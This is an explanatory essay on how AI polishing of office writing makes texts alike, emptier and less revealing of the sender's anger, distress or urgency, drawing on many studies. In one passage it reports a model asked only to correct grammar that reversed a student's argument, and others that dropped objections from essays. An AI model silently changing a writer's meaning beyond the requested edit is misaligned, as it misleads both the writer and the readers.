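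Huang and colleagues also found that companies whose language was more like everyone else's got a more negative initial reaction from the stock market. Investors may take generic language as a sign that a company has little new to report. But disappointing results could also explain the pattern, since they give executives a reason to hide behind generic language and would lower the share price on their own.

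### Why the texts converge

The process starts with how developers train the models. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that training a model to predict the next word favours common phrasing over rare, and that what counts as common reflects the habits of well-off English speakers in rich countries. They also cite research in which preference training further reduced variety of style.

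One reason may be how developers automate preference training. People can't judge every answer, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested reward models against human judgement by having 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The models matched the average human rating less well among answers that people considered about equally good.

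Suppose there are ten equally good ways to open an email. Ideally, a model would keep using all ten, but if the reward model scores one slightly higher for no good reason, training will push the model towards that one. Jiang and colleagues didn't train a model this way to demonstrate the effect, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

People may end up with similar messages even if they use different companies' tools. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. Average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. The reason for the similarity is unclear, because companies keep their training methods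 secret. Their models may have learned from much of the same text, or from text that other models wrote.

These scores are less striking given that different ideas can score about 0.7 when they answer the same request. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of them. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32% had a similarity above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so the answers still show some convergence.

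We also don't know how varied people's own answers would be. Jiang and colleagues had no human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but suspected that an LLM had written most of them.

Even so, some answers were clearly more common than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the answers may accurately reflect human habit. But a person who accepts the first answer instead of looking for a more unusual metaphor will usually get the river.

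Better instructions help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried telling the model to avoid clichés or the metaphor most models would choose. With the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the total number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

All these tests used short requests, so the model had to supply the content. When people use AI to polish messages, each person supplies a different draft, so ten different complaints about a spec are more likely to come back as ten different emails. Polished messages are therefore more likely to become alike in their greetings, transitions and tone than in the complaints themselves.

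How alike people's texts become also depends on how far each person adopts the tool's style. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, express this in a formula. If *r* is the style a writer prefers, *q* is the model's style, and λ is the writer's conformity on a scale from 0 to 1, then over time the writer's style settles at:

(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*

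Take the three writers who scored 4, 8 and 12, and suppose the model's style scores 10. If λ is 0.25, they end up at 5.5, 8.5 and 11.5, with a variance of 6. If λ is 0.75, they end up at 8.5, 9.5 and 10.5, and the variance is only 0.7. (The paper treats style as a set of frequencies instead of a single score, but the averaging works in the same way.)

In the formula, retraining the model on its users' texts changes *q*, so it moves the style on which everyone converges. If all the writers conform equally, though, retraining leaves the distances between them unchanged. Personalised models can preserve more variety because each writer then has a different *q*. Thejaswi and colleagues tested this theory only on simulated writers, so their work doesn't estimate how much office workers conform.

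### Paying people to be original

People conform less when they have a reason to differ. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write a short story and another 400 to write a 100- to 125-word pitch for a digital camera, which is closer to ordinary office writing. Half of each group had access to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and had to consult it at least once. Regardless of chatbot access, half could earn a bonus for being more original than others, and half for meeting a quality standard.

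The researchers measured similarity in eleven ways, seven of which used embeddings, because no single measure captures everything that makes texts alike. Texts written with AI were significantly more alike than those written without it in 19 of 28 embedding comparisons across the two tasks.

Among people who used AI, the reward for originality made pitches significantly more diverse on six of the seven embedding measures. The stories mostly changed in the same direction, but the differences weren't significant in that smaller group. Even with the reward, AI-assisted writing was less diverse than writing by people working alone.

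Most of the difference in similarity seems to have come from the participants' own editing. By the embedding measures, the chatbot's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted with its help. Many of its stories began with some version of "I woke up". People rewarded for originality kept using the chatbot but copied less of its text. In the pitches, AI typically supplied 67% of the wording with the originality reward and 87% with the quality reward. Story writers rewarded for originality spent up to 50% longer on their instructions to the chatbot, but this added little diversity.

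Participants with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, perhaps because they trusted it more or had learned to save effort. Familiarity with the tool didn't make their writing more distinctive.

An LLM judge scored texts written for the originality reward somewhat lower on organisation and clarity. But when Jo and Raghavan compared pitches with the same quality score, those written for originality were still more diverse, so worse writing doesn't explain all of the extra diversity.

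Only the most original participants could win the originality bonus, while anyone who wrote well enough could earn the one for quality, so competition may also have contributed to the results. More than 80% of people with the chatbot asked it for at least one complete draft, which is generating text rather than polishing it. Someone who polishes their own draft starts with text that is already distinct. The lesson for polishing is that the final edit matters. However, few employers give a bonus for an original status report, and an employee with many emails to answer has good reason to accept the chatbot's default wording.

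### When sameness does harm

Sameness does harm when it removes differences that a reader would have used. An investor choosing between companies wants to know how they differ, and an employer reading a pile of cover letters wants to know how the applicants differ. A manager who asks eight people how to prevent late specs wants more than one idea. But if ten project leads open their emails with the same greeting, Sam loses very little, as long as each email makes clear which spec the lead needs and when.

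When messages become more alike, the harm often falls on people other than the writer. Thejaswi and colleagues theorize that each writer who adopts the common style gains clarity and appears fluent, but ignores the value a distinctive text would have had for others. Everyone may therefore conform more than is best for the group, even though each person is making a sensible choice.

The theory also allows for useful conformity, such as that of a standard form. An accounts clerk with two hundred expense claims needs the date, amount and purpose in the same place on each. Individual style would slow the clerk down and cause mistakes. The sameness also makes important differences, such as an unusually large amount, easier to spot.

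Safety notices should be similar to one another but distinct from routine messages. They should use the same words for the same instruction, because if one notice says "isolate the machine" and the next says "switch off the machine", a worker may wonder whether these are different actions. An AI tool that varies the wording to avoid repetition would do harm. A notice also has to stand out from everything else on the wall or in the inbox. If people use AI to give every message about the car park a bold heading and an "important reminder", the notice about the machine stands out less.

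In an accident report, the entries for time and place should be uniform, but the description should differ whenever the accidents do. Suppose one worker writes "slipped on oil by press 4 again" and another writes "caught my boot on the loose grating by press 4". An AI tool could help the safety officer by putting both into plain, correct sentences that still mention the oil and the grating. If it turns both into "an employee lost their footing near press 4", the officer can't tell that there are two hazards to fix.

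## Whether polished messages say less

Vapid text offers few specific facts, commitments or judgements for its length. For example, "An employee lost their footing near press 4" would be a poor entry in an accident report, even if no other entry were worded like it, because it leaves out the oil the employee slipped on.

How similar texts are is a separate matter from how much information they contain. A checklist for starting a machine has the same wording every morning, yet every line gives the operator something to do. Ten directors could each give a speech for a retiring colleague, all with different jokes and metaphors, and the audience could still learn nothing about what any of those colleagues had done.

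### Two tests for empty text

One test is to count the specific facts, commitments and judgements that the reader can use per hundred words. The other is to ask whether the message would still fit if two other people were exchanging it.

The blunt draft to Sam makes six specific points: the spec was late, it had been late before, the team lost three days, the lead needs the final version, the deadline is Tuesday noon, and a later delivery means missing the Acme date. The complete rewrite keeps all six. The vague rewrite keeps only one, that the lead wants the final version. (The thanks don't count, because they would suit any piece of work.)

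| Version | Words | Specific points | Points per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt draft | 25 | 6 | 24.0 |
| Complete rewrite | 39 | 6 | 15.4 |
| Vague rewrite | 62 | 1 | 1.6 |

The complete rewrite is less dense than the draft only because politeness adds words. Sam still learns everything, so it helps to look at the number of points as well as the density. Padding takes Sam a few more seconds to read, but if the message leaves out the deadline, the team could miss the Acme date.

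The other test gives the same result. If "spec" were changed to "budget", thousands of people could send the vague version to thousands of others, but the complete version fits only someone who has waited more than once for a late spec from Sam.

Both tests need some judgement. "The car park closes at six tonight" would fit almost any sender and recipient, but it is useful to anyone who has parked there. An email listing the spec's font, page count and file size would score well on density but wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know when the spec would arrive.

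### Whether readers agree on what is empty

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to make such judgements measurable. "Slop" is a popular term for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. The researchers asked 19 experts in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop, and sorted the answers into seven qualities. One was density, the amount of substance relative to length, which is close to the first test above. Others included relevance, factual accuracy and tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked faults in news articles and short answers to search queries.

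The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of editors scored between 0.07 and 0.21. They agreed more, at 0.55, on whether a text had a problem with density. Agreement on density was only 0.17 by another common statistic, but Shaib and colleagues consider that statistic less reliable here because the editors used the labels at different rates. The editors had discussed the labels in three guided sessions, so untrained colleagues would probably agree less.

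Low density helped predict which news articles the editors called slop. In the search answers, which averaged 55 words, factual errors and poor structure mattered more. Many office emails are closer in length to those answers than to a news article, so a wrong date may annoy a reader more than an unnecessary sentence does.

LLMs were poor judges of slop. Using the same guide as the editors, OpenAI's GPT-5 labeled 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labeled about 34%, and its choices matched theirs no better than chance. When the researchers asked about one fault at a time, GPT-5 mostly agreed with the editors about which articles had a density problem, but it rarely highlighted the same passages. Newer models may do better, but senders still have little reason to trust an AI tool's answer about whether its own rewrite is empty.

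### What happens to an argument

Abdulhai and colleagues studied whether LLMs change what people's texts argue. In one study, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked.

Of those 55, 28 used the chatbot lightly. They looked for information, asked for advice or had it write a small part of the text, and 12 of them refused to let it generate any of the essay. The other 27 used it heavily. The share of essays that took a neutral position, according to an LLM judge, was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people without a chatbot. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone and found the writing no easier.

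The study randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money may have been the most willing to let a chatbot write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. A randomised comparison would be between all 55 people with access and the 45 without.

A neutral essay can still make a definite claim. One light user took neither side, concluding that money doesn't create happiness but may give people the conditions to seek it, since someone worried about next week's bills has little room for joy.

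The paper's other experiment is closer to polishing because it started with existing drafts. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from correcting the grammar to expanding the text.

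The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly, in various directions, as measured by sentence embeddings. The models' revisions generally changed it more and moved the essays in a common direction, towards support for self-driving cars. Some of the published examples also became vaguer. One student listed four benefits of the cars and four objections, including that they would take profit from other parts of the economy and that they can't always make a decision. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, kept all four benefits but reduced the objections to saying that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. In another essay, Gemini removed a reference to *Back to the Future* and added the noncommittal statement that wide use of the cars "presents a complex dual potential".

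Claude Haiku's edit of a third essay is more worrying because the instruction was only to revise the grammar. The student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars. Haiku reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which no longer supports the student's conclusion. It kept that conclusion but deleted "perhaps".

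The instructions strongly affected how much the meaning changed. When the models were given a grammar instruction and no expert comments, the essays' embeddings moved by only 0.010 to 0.013. Adding the comments roughly tripled that movement. Some comments concerned claims and evidence, so they conflicted with the grammar instruction. A worker who asks only for a grammar check doesn't create that conflict.

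The paper also reports large changes under an instruction it calls minimal, but that instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". It moved the essays edited by Gemini and GPT-5 mini by 0.24 to 0.35 (measured with a different embedding model), while a grammar instruction moved them by 0.04 to 0.05. Someone who wants small changes is therefore better off asking for corrections and avoiding the word "rewrite".

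Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at a professional setting, reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. They chose papers that had one review by a person and one by an LLM, according to a detection program. The LLM reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a ten-point scale. (The paper's abstract gives the gap as a full point.) The LLM reviews also mentioned clarity less often and reproducibility more often. But the reviewers who used an LLM had generated their text with it, so the result is weak evidence about people who polish a review they have written themselves.

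### How a similarity score can miss a lost deadline

Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment seems to show that rewrites keep most of the original's meaning, since 87% of them had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with the original. But an embedding summarises a whole text, so the similarity could stay high even if a rewrite dropped a detail that takes up only one sentence, such as a deadline.

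Suppose an email has ten sentences about one project, any two of which have a similarity of 0.5, and the email's embedding is the sum of its sentences' embeddings, each with a length of 1. Real models combine them in more complicated ways. An LLM replaces the sentence that gave the deadline with a kind remark about the project and keeps the other nine. The remark has a similarity of 0.5 with each of the original ten sentences.

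Pairing every old sentence with every new one gives 100 pairs. Nine pairs contain the same sentence twice and score 1, and the other 91 score 0.5, for a total of 54.5. Pairing the original email with itself gives ten pairs that score 1 and 90 that score 0.5, for a total of 55, as does pairing the rewrite with itself. The similarity of the two emails is therefore 54.5 ÷ 55, or 0.99, even though the rewrite omits the deadline.

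A reversed claim can be just as hard to detect. Claude Haiku's edit keeps the comparison of benefits and drawbacks and the conclusion that America isn't ready. Because most of the words and the whole topic stay the same, an embedding that mainly reflects topic would hardly change.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A rewrite can keep nearly all of a text's meaning and still get the most important point wrong. Neither average similarity scores nor a few striking examples show how often that happens. Researchers could measure it by listing the facts, commitments and judgements in several hundred real drafts and checking which ones remain after polishing. A sender can do the same for a single email. The lead's draft has only six points, and checking them against the rewrite takes less time than writing to Sam again.

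### Surveys of "workslop"

In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-made emails, reports, slide decks, code and other work that looks finished but lacks substance. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports on their survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, 40% of whom had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of all the work they received. Each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

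The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. In a company of 10,000 people where 40% are affected, that comes to about $9 million a year ($186 × 12 months × 4,000 employees). The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) notes that the calculation rests on respondents' own estimates of their salaries and the time they lost. People may remember the worst cases best, and they may blame AI for a bad report that a colleague wrote without it.

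The survey's most quoted figure, that 53% of workers admit to sending workslop, could include someone who once forwarded a hasty summary. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) explains that respondents were asked how much of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. The 53% includes everyone who admitted to sending such work at least some of the time. One in ten said at least half of the AI-generated work they sent was like this, which is better evidence of a habit.

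BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the results. Robichaux is its chief executive, and its summary of the survey ends by advertising its platform as the answer. That doesn't make the figures false, and Hancock, who leads the Stanford lab, is an established researcher who co-wrote the paper that defined AI-mediated communication. But the finding that workers who trust their team send 61% less workslop suits a company that sells coaching, and it is only a correlation. Careful workers may earn their colleagues' trust, or people in good teams may be less willing to admit to sending poor work.

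The 2026 article draws on the same 1,150 people, so it doesn't show whether workslop has become more common. According to The Next Web, another *Harvard Business Review* article from June 2026 argues that workslop gradually damages a company's store of knowledge because employees stop trusting internal documents. The article draws only on existing evidence.

Other surveys suggest the problem is real, though they measure different things. In Lockey and Gillespie's own global research, reported in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (2025), 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9% of respondents described AI as moving work from the sender to the reader.

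Most of this concerns people who had AI produce the content. A worker who asks for a market analysis without knowing the market has nothing of substance to put into it. But the lead who writes to Sam already knows what went wrong and when the spec is due, so polishing can only hide or remove that information. A careful sender can prevent this by reading the rewrite before sending it.

### Whether finding the words is part of the thinking

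A deeper objection is that people often don't know quite what they think until they try to write it down. On this view, senders who let a tool supply the wording skip some of the thinking, even if they approve every sentence.

Orwell (1946), in *Politics and the English Language*, made a version of this argument about human writers. He described bad modern prose as long strips of words that someone else has already put in order. A careful writer, he argued, first asks "What am I trying to say?" and then looks for words that will express it, instead of lazily letting ready-made phrases come crowding in. Such phrases will "even think your thoughts for you, to a certain extent". They can also hide the writer's meaning from the writer, who can use a phrase like "achieve a radical transformation" without deciding what will change.

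The argument applies most clearly to generating a message. Someone who polishes a draft has already done some of the thinking, but revision involves decisions too. If the lead softens the email by hand, they have to decide what to do with the word "again", and so whether they are complaining about one late spec or about a pattern. If an LLM replaces the sentence with "Timely handoffs make a real difference to the whole team", the lead can approve it without having decided whether to blame Sam.

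The essays about money are consistent with Orwell's argument but don't confirm it. No questionnaire collected participants' opinions on money and happiness before they wrote. A heavy user's neutral essay would show that the tool had replaced thinking only if the writer had never formed a view, but the writer may have had one and used the chatbot's text instead of expressing it.

A rewrite can also prompt thought. The lead may read "whenever you have a chance", realise that the deadline is the whole point of the email, and put it in the first line. And many messages, such as a note that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, leave nothing to work out, so the writer loses no insight by letting AI word them.

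The most obvious reply to using Orwell's argument against AI is that office prose was empty long before LLMs. In 1946, Orwell was complaining about people. He noticed that writers with the habit find it easier to write "In my opinion it is not an unjustifiable assumption that" than "I think". Shaib and colleagues found that readers can take human writing for slop. So an empty polished email doesn't prove that AI made it empty. The fair comparison is with what the same person would have sent without help.

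By that standard, the effect depends on the writer. A manager who already fills every update with "moving forward" and "key learnings" has little substance to lose, and might send a better email after asking an LLM to shorten it. The lead has more to lose. The draft to Sam was rude but had no filler, partly because someone in a hurry doesn't type forty unnecessary words. A polishing tool can add them with no effort from the writer.

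## What a reader can still tell about the sender

The complete rewrite of the lead's email keeps every fact Sam needs but hides how annoyed the lead was. Swearing, capitals, a missing greeting and a row of exclamation marks are all evidence of how angry, rude or upset a sender was. Polishing can remove that evidence even if the reader never suspects AI. Sourati and colleagues' classifiers tried to predict lasting traits, such as age and gender, rather than passing states like these.

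### Measuring what gets through

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured how much of this evidence survives polishing. The study used 33,841 English messages from public research collections, including tweets, online comments, requests and reactions to news stories. People had already rated the messages for qualities such as toxicity (roughly, how hostile or abusive a comment is), politeness and distress.

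Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then polished the messages. Three were Qwen models from Alibaba, and the fourth was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The main instruction was one an office worker might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

Chen and Chen used classifiers in place of human readers. For each quality, they trained a classifier on up to 4,000 original messages to predict the human ratings, then ran it on the original and polished versions of messages not used in training. They checked its predictions for both versions against the human rating of the original, since rewriting a message doesn't change how its sender felt.

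Retention is the correlation between the classifier's scores and the human ratings after polishing, divided by the same correlation before polishing. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.830 on the original comments and 0.345 on Llama's polished versions, so retention was 42%. Because the correlation compares rankings, retention would be 100% if polishing made every comment milder but left their order unchanged.

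Polishing can reverse which of two comments seems more toxic. In one pair, human raters had scored the originals 0.17 and 0.89 for toxicity, and the classifier scored them 0.33 and 0.93. After Llama polished them, the classifier scored them 0.04 and 0.01, so the openly hostile writer now seemed slightly milder than the other. In one of the comments, Llama had changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

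### Hostility and rudeness suffer most

The table shows retention for the model that changed the messages least, the one that changed them most, and a control in which software translated each message into German and back.

| | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | German and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text changed | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| Toxicity | 94% | 42% | 92% |
| Politeness | 97% | 67% | 89% |
| Distress | 101% | 86% | 98% |
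| Emotion intensity | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Empathy | 105% | 95% | 100% |
| Irony | 101% | 101% | 97% |

(Above 100%, the classifier did slightly better on the polished messages than on the originals. Irony is a yes-or-no rating, so it needed a different measure of accuracy.)

Qwen3 14B kept 94 to 105% of every social signal, largely because it left most of the text unchanged. But the amount of rewording can't be the whole explanation. Translation changed twice as much text as Qwen3 14B and still kept 92% of the toxicity signal, presumably because translation software isn't designed to make text more polite.

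Across all fourteen conditions, which included other instructions, toxicity retention fell by 9.7 points and politeness retention by 7.8 points for each tenth of a message rewritten. Retention fell by 2.5 points for emotion intensity, 2.1 for distress, and less than one each for irony, empathy, topic and sentiment (whether a message is positive or negative). At those rates, a polish that changes 30% of the text would lower toxicity retention by about 29 points but leave the topic almost unchanged.

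This is because Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, repeated punctuation from 84% and intensifiers from 65%. Style guides advise against all three, and people also use them to show hostility. Profanity alone correlated at 0.46 with the toxicity ratings.

Llama's polishing changed the most hostile messages most, lowering the classifier's readings by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth of comments and by only 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. Some differences among mild comments survived, but the very hostile ones ended up much alike. Llama also declined to polish 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity set, nearly all of them hostile, and Chen and Chen left these out of the main figures.

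### Shift and collapse

A reader who knows that everyone polishes their messages with AI might learn to take that into account when judging the sender. Whether that works depends on how polishing has changed the differences between messages.

Suppose three leads write to Sam, and their drafts rate 3, 5 and 8 for anger. If polishing takes two points off each, Sam sees 1, 3 and 6, and can learn to add the two points back. Chen and Chen call this a shift. They call it a collapse when polishing turns all three drafts into nearly the same courteous email. Sam then sees 1, 1 and 1, and no adjustment will reveal which lead was furious.

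To separate the two, Chen and Chen trained new classifiers on polished messages paired with the original human ratings. For toxicity, this raised the correlation from 0.345 to 0.533. Polishing had lowered it by 0.485, so retraining recovered 39% of the loss. For politeness, it recovered 54%. They count the remaining loss as collapse.

Disclosure alone helped much less. When they told an LLM that an AI tool had polished the messages and asked it to judge what the original writer felt, its toxicity gap shrank by 6%.

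The 61% of the toxicity loss that remained is probably an upper estimate of the collapse, because a better classifier, or one given more examples, might find traces this one missed. A colleague also has information beyond the text. Sam knows that the spec was late twice and how the lead usually writes, and can call to ask.

### Asking the model to keep the tone

Another instruction was to preserve the writer's "exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity". With it, Qwen3 14B kept all of the toxicity signal but did very little polishing, changing only 2% of the text. Llama still changed 37%, about as much as before, but its toxicity retention rose from 42% to 64%, which suggests that the instruction affected which words it replaced. Its distress retention fell from 86% to 82%.

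When asked only to correct grammar, spelling and punctuation, both models kept at least 98% of every signal. Asking for a more professional message, a very natural request at work, did the most damage. Llama then kept only 28% of the toxicity signal, and even Qwen3 14B kept only 60%.

Larger commercial models only partly follow such requests. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style, such as contractions and word length. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average change by 32%. The request roughly halved the effect on emotion words but did little to stop the models removing first-person pronouns. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The experiment measured only style,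 so it doesn't show how much anger a reader would still notice.

### How far this applies to work email

The models that Chen and Chen tested are small by current standards, and they gave very different results. Commercial tools may preserve more than Llama 3.1 8B did or less than Qwen3 14B did.

Online comments contain abuse that few people would send to a colleague, so the politeness results, which come from requests, are probably a better guide to office email than the toxicity results. The bluntest emails also changed most in Nguyen and colleagues' personnel game.

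A larger gap in the evidence is that no person read the polished messages. People may be worse readers than the classifiers, in which case polishing would remove less that they could have detected. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes experiments by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger in which participants judged the emotions in emails from friends and strangers. Participants could tell that a writer was angry but not how angry, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. If Sam can't tell annoyance from rage in a blunt email from the lead, polishing can't take that ability away, but it can still hide that the lead is angry.

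### A rude manager made civil

Suppose a manager types "Are you stupid? The figures are wrong AGAIN. Fix them NOW!!!" and an AI tool turns it into "The figures are still wrong. Please correct them today." The employee knows what to do and is spared an insult. The manager avoids an argument and keeps a bad mood private. Chen and Chen acknowledge that polishing gives senders some privacy, which matters because readers can use a sender's emotional state against them.

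An insult also does harm in itself, whatever it reveals about the sender. Call centres give some idea of how people benefit from being spared that harm. In 2026 the Japanese company SoftBank launched a service that makes angry callers' voices calmer without changing their words. In pilot trials, it reduced the mental burden on staff by more than 30%, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026). SoftBank leaves some of the anger in so that operators can understand the situation, as BGR's *Tech Giant SoftBank Built Emotion-Canceling AI For Its Employees* explains. The operators' employer chooses the filter, and operators can know that a caller may be angrier than he sounds, whereas the sender of a polished message chooses to polish it and the reader may not know.

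If a manager's contempt is lasting, polishing it out of emails can deprive an employee of a warning that the manager plans to get rid of them. It can also make bullies harder for a personnel department to find. Chen and Chen simulated a system that ranks senders by hostility when half of them polish with Llama. Among the most hostile tenth of senders, the system found 73% of those who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who polished. A company that scanned email this way would mostly catch hostile people who hadn't polished their messages, although the classifier was trained on original messages and a retrained one would probably do better.

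Softening an angry message therefore helps both the sender and the employee when the anger is passing and the message still includes the complaint. When the hostility is part of a pattern, softening mainly helps the sender. The employee is still better off without the insults, but has less warning and less proof of the hostility.

### An urgent warning made mild

Suppose a machine operator writes "STOP using press 4!!! The guard is loose and someone will lose a hand." The polished version reads "I wanted to flag a possible concern with the guard on press 4, which may need attention." Losing the urgency helps nobody, including the operator, who wanted someone to act.

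Chen and Chen didn't measure urgency, but aviation researchers have studied what happens when people soften warnings themselves. *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (Goguen, Linde and Murphy, 1986) analysed cockpit transcripts from eight accidents. On average, proposals the captain didn't take up were worded more softly than those he approved. This is only a correlation, and crew members may have been more tentative about their weaker ideas.

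A go-between can soften a message too. *'We Need Priority Please'* (Cookson, 2015) examines the crash of Avianca Flight 052, which ran out of fuel near New York in 1990. The captain repeatedly told the first officer to report a fuel emergency. The first officer told air traffic control that the plane was running out of fuel, but asked for "priority" and never used the word "emergency". Investigators found several causes, so the wording alone doesn't explain the crash. But the case shows how a go-between can pass on the main fact and still leave out the word the listener needs to know how to treat it.

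A warning can be urgent without being rude. In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) asked 63 airline pilots to rate ways of getting a colleague to correct an error. The pilots rated "I think we need to deviate right about now" as more effective than the command "Turn 30° right", even when the risk was high. They also preferred requests that came with a reason. These ratings are opinions about what would work while keeping good relations in the crew, and nobody tested them in flight. Still, they suggest that an AI tool could safely drop the operator's capitals if it wrote "The guard on press 4 is loose and someone could lose a hand. We need to stop the press now."

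Senders sometimes use strong wording because milder wording has failed. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reproduces a weekly activity report by the engineer Robert Ebeling, who was trying to get managers to support the team working on the rocket's seals. He wrote "help!" and "this is a red flag", both of which a polishing tool might well have removed as unprofessional. Even this wording wasn't enough, and the shuttle was destroyed after a seal failed. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that customers of a bureaucratic company may need very strong wording to get their complaints through.

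### A distressed colleague made calm

In Chen and Chen's study, polishing by Llama raised the classifier's distress scores for writers at every level of distress, by 0.61 standard deviations for the calmest and 0.27 for the most distressed. This fits Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that LLM edits add emotional words. Distressed writers stood out less after polishing because calmer writers' scores rose more. A manager would find it slightly harder to decide whom to check on.

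The effect is modest, since 86% of the distress signal remained, and uncertain, because the test used only 372 short essays. The writers were also reacting to news stories, which is different from being unable to cope with their own work.

Changes in rhythm may also matter. One of van Nuenen's examples is a breathless account of a break-up. GPT-5.4 kept the statement that the writer was "absolutely broken", but it split the run-on sentences into tidy ones and changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". A reader would still know the writer was distressed, but the new version sounds more composed.

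*Lost Before Translation* (2026) provides a little evidence from human readers. Participants rated an intensely emotional post 6.02 for genuineness in its original form and 4.74 after AI systems had passed it along about a hundred times. Polishing a message once would presumably lower the rating much less.

Readers can probably still tell that a sender is distressed after an AI rewrite if the sender said so outright, but a hint is more likely to be lost. "Fine, I'll do the whole report myself then, like last time" could become "I'm happy to take on the report", and a manager who would have noticed the strain in the first version will thank the sender for the second. That helps a sender who wanted to keep the strain private, but if the complaint was a way of asking for help, the rewrite harms both of them by hiding it. In that case, the sender would do better to write "I can't finish this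 report alone" and check that the sentence is still there before sending.

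## Why cheap polish can weaken a message as evidence of effort

Careful wording usually shows that someone put effort into a message, and readers draw conclusions from that effort. A cover letter written for a particular job makes the applicant look keen and capable, and a project update with no writing mistakes suggests that someone checked the figures. These conclusions may no longer be reliable if an LLM can supply the wording in seconds. Most of the evidence comes from job applications, because employers often have to judge strangers by what they write.

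### How a costly letter separates applicants

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a quality because people without that quality find the act harder or more expensive. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used the idea to explain how employers choose between applicants whose productivity they can't observe. His main example was education. If productive people find studying easier, employers can sensibly pay graduates more, even if the course taught them nothing useful. Spence counted time and unpleasantness as costs, as well as money.

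The critical assumption is that the signal is easier for able people to send. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

Suppose half of all applicants are able, and being thought able by the employer is worth 3 units of effort to any applicant. Writing a tailored letter takes an able applicant 1 unit and a less able applicant 4. Then an LLM reduces the effort to 0.2 units for both.

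| | Able worker | Less able worker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a letter without AI | 1 | 4 |
| Net gain from writing it | 2 | −1 |
| Cost of a letter with AI | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Net gain, if employers still trust letters | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Without AI, only able workers write tailored letters, so an employer who receives one can be sure its writer is able. When AI lets everyone write one, a tailored letter leaves the employer with a 50% chance that its writer is able, the same as before they opened it.

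Applicants can't just stop writing letters at that point, because an employer might take a missing letter as a bad sign. If a 50% chance of being able is worth half of 3, each applicant now gains 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. This is better for less able workers, who used to gain nothing, and worse for able workers, who used to gain 2.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, and one of them applied the term in Fortune to AI-written cover letters that make any applicant look keen. But a low-cost signal can still work if less able workers find it too expensive to send. If AI had cut the able worker's cost to 0.2 and the less able worker's only to 3.5, the letter would work as well as before.

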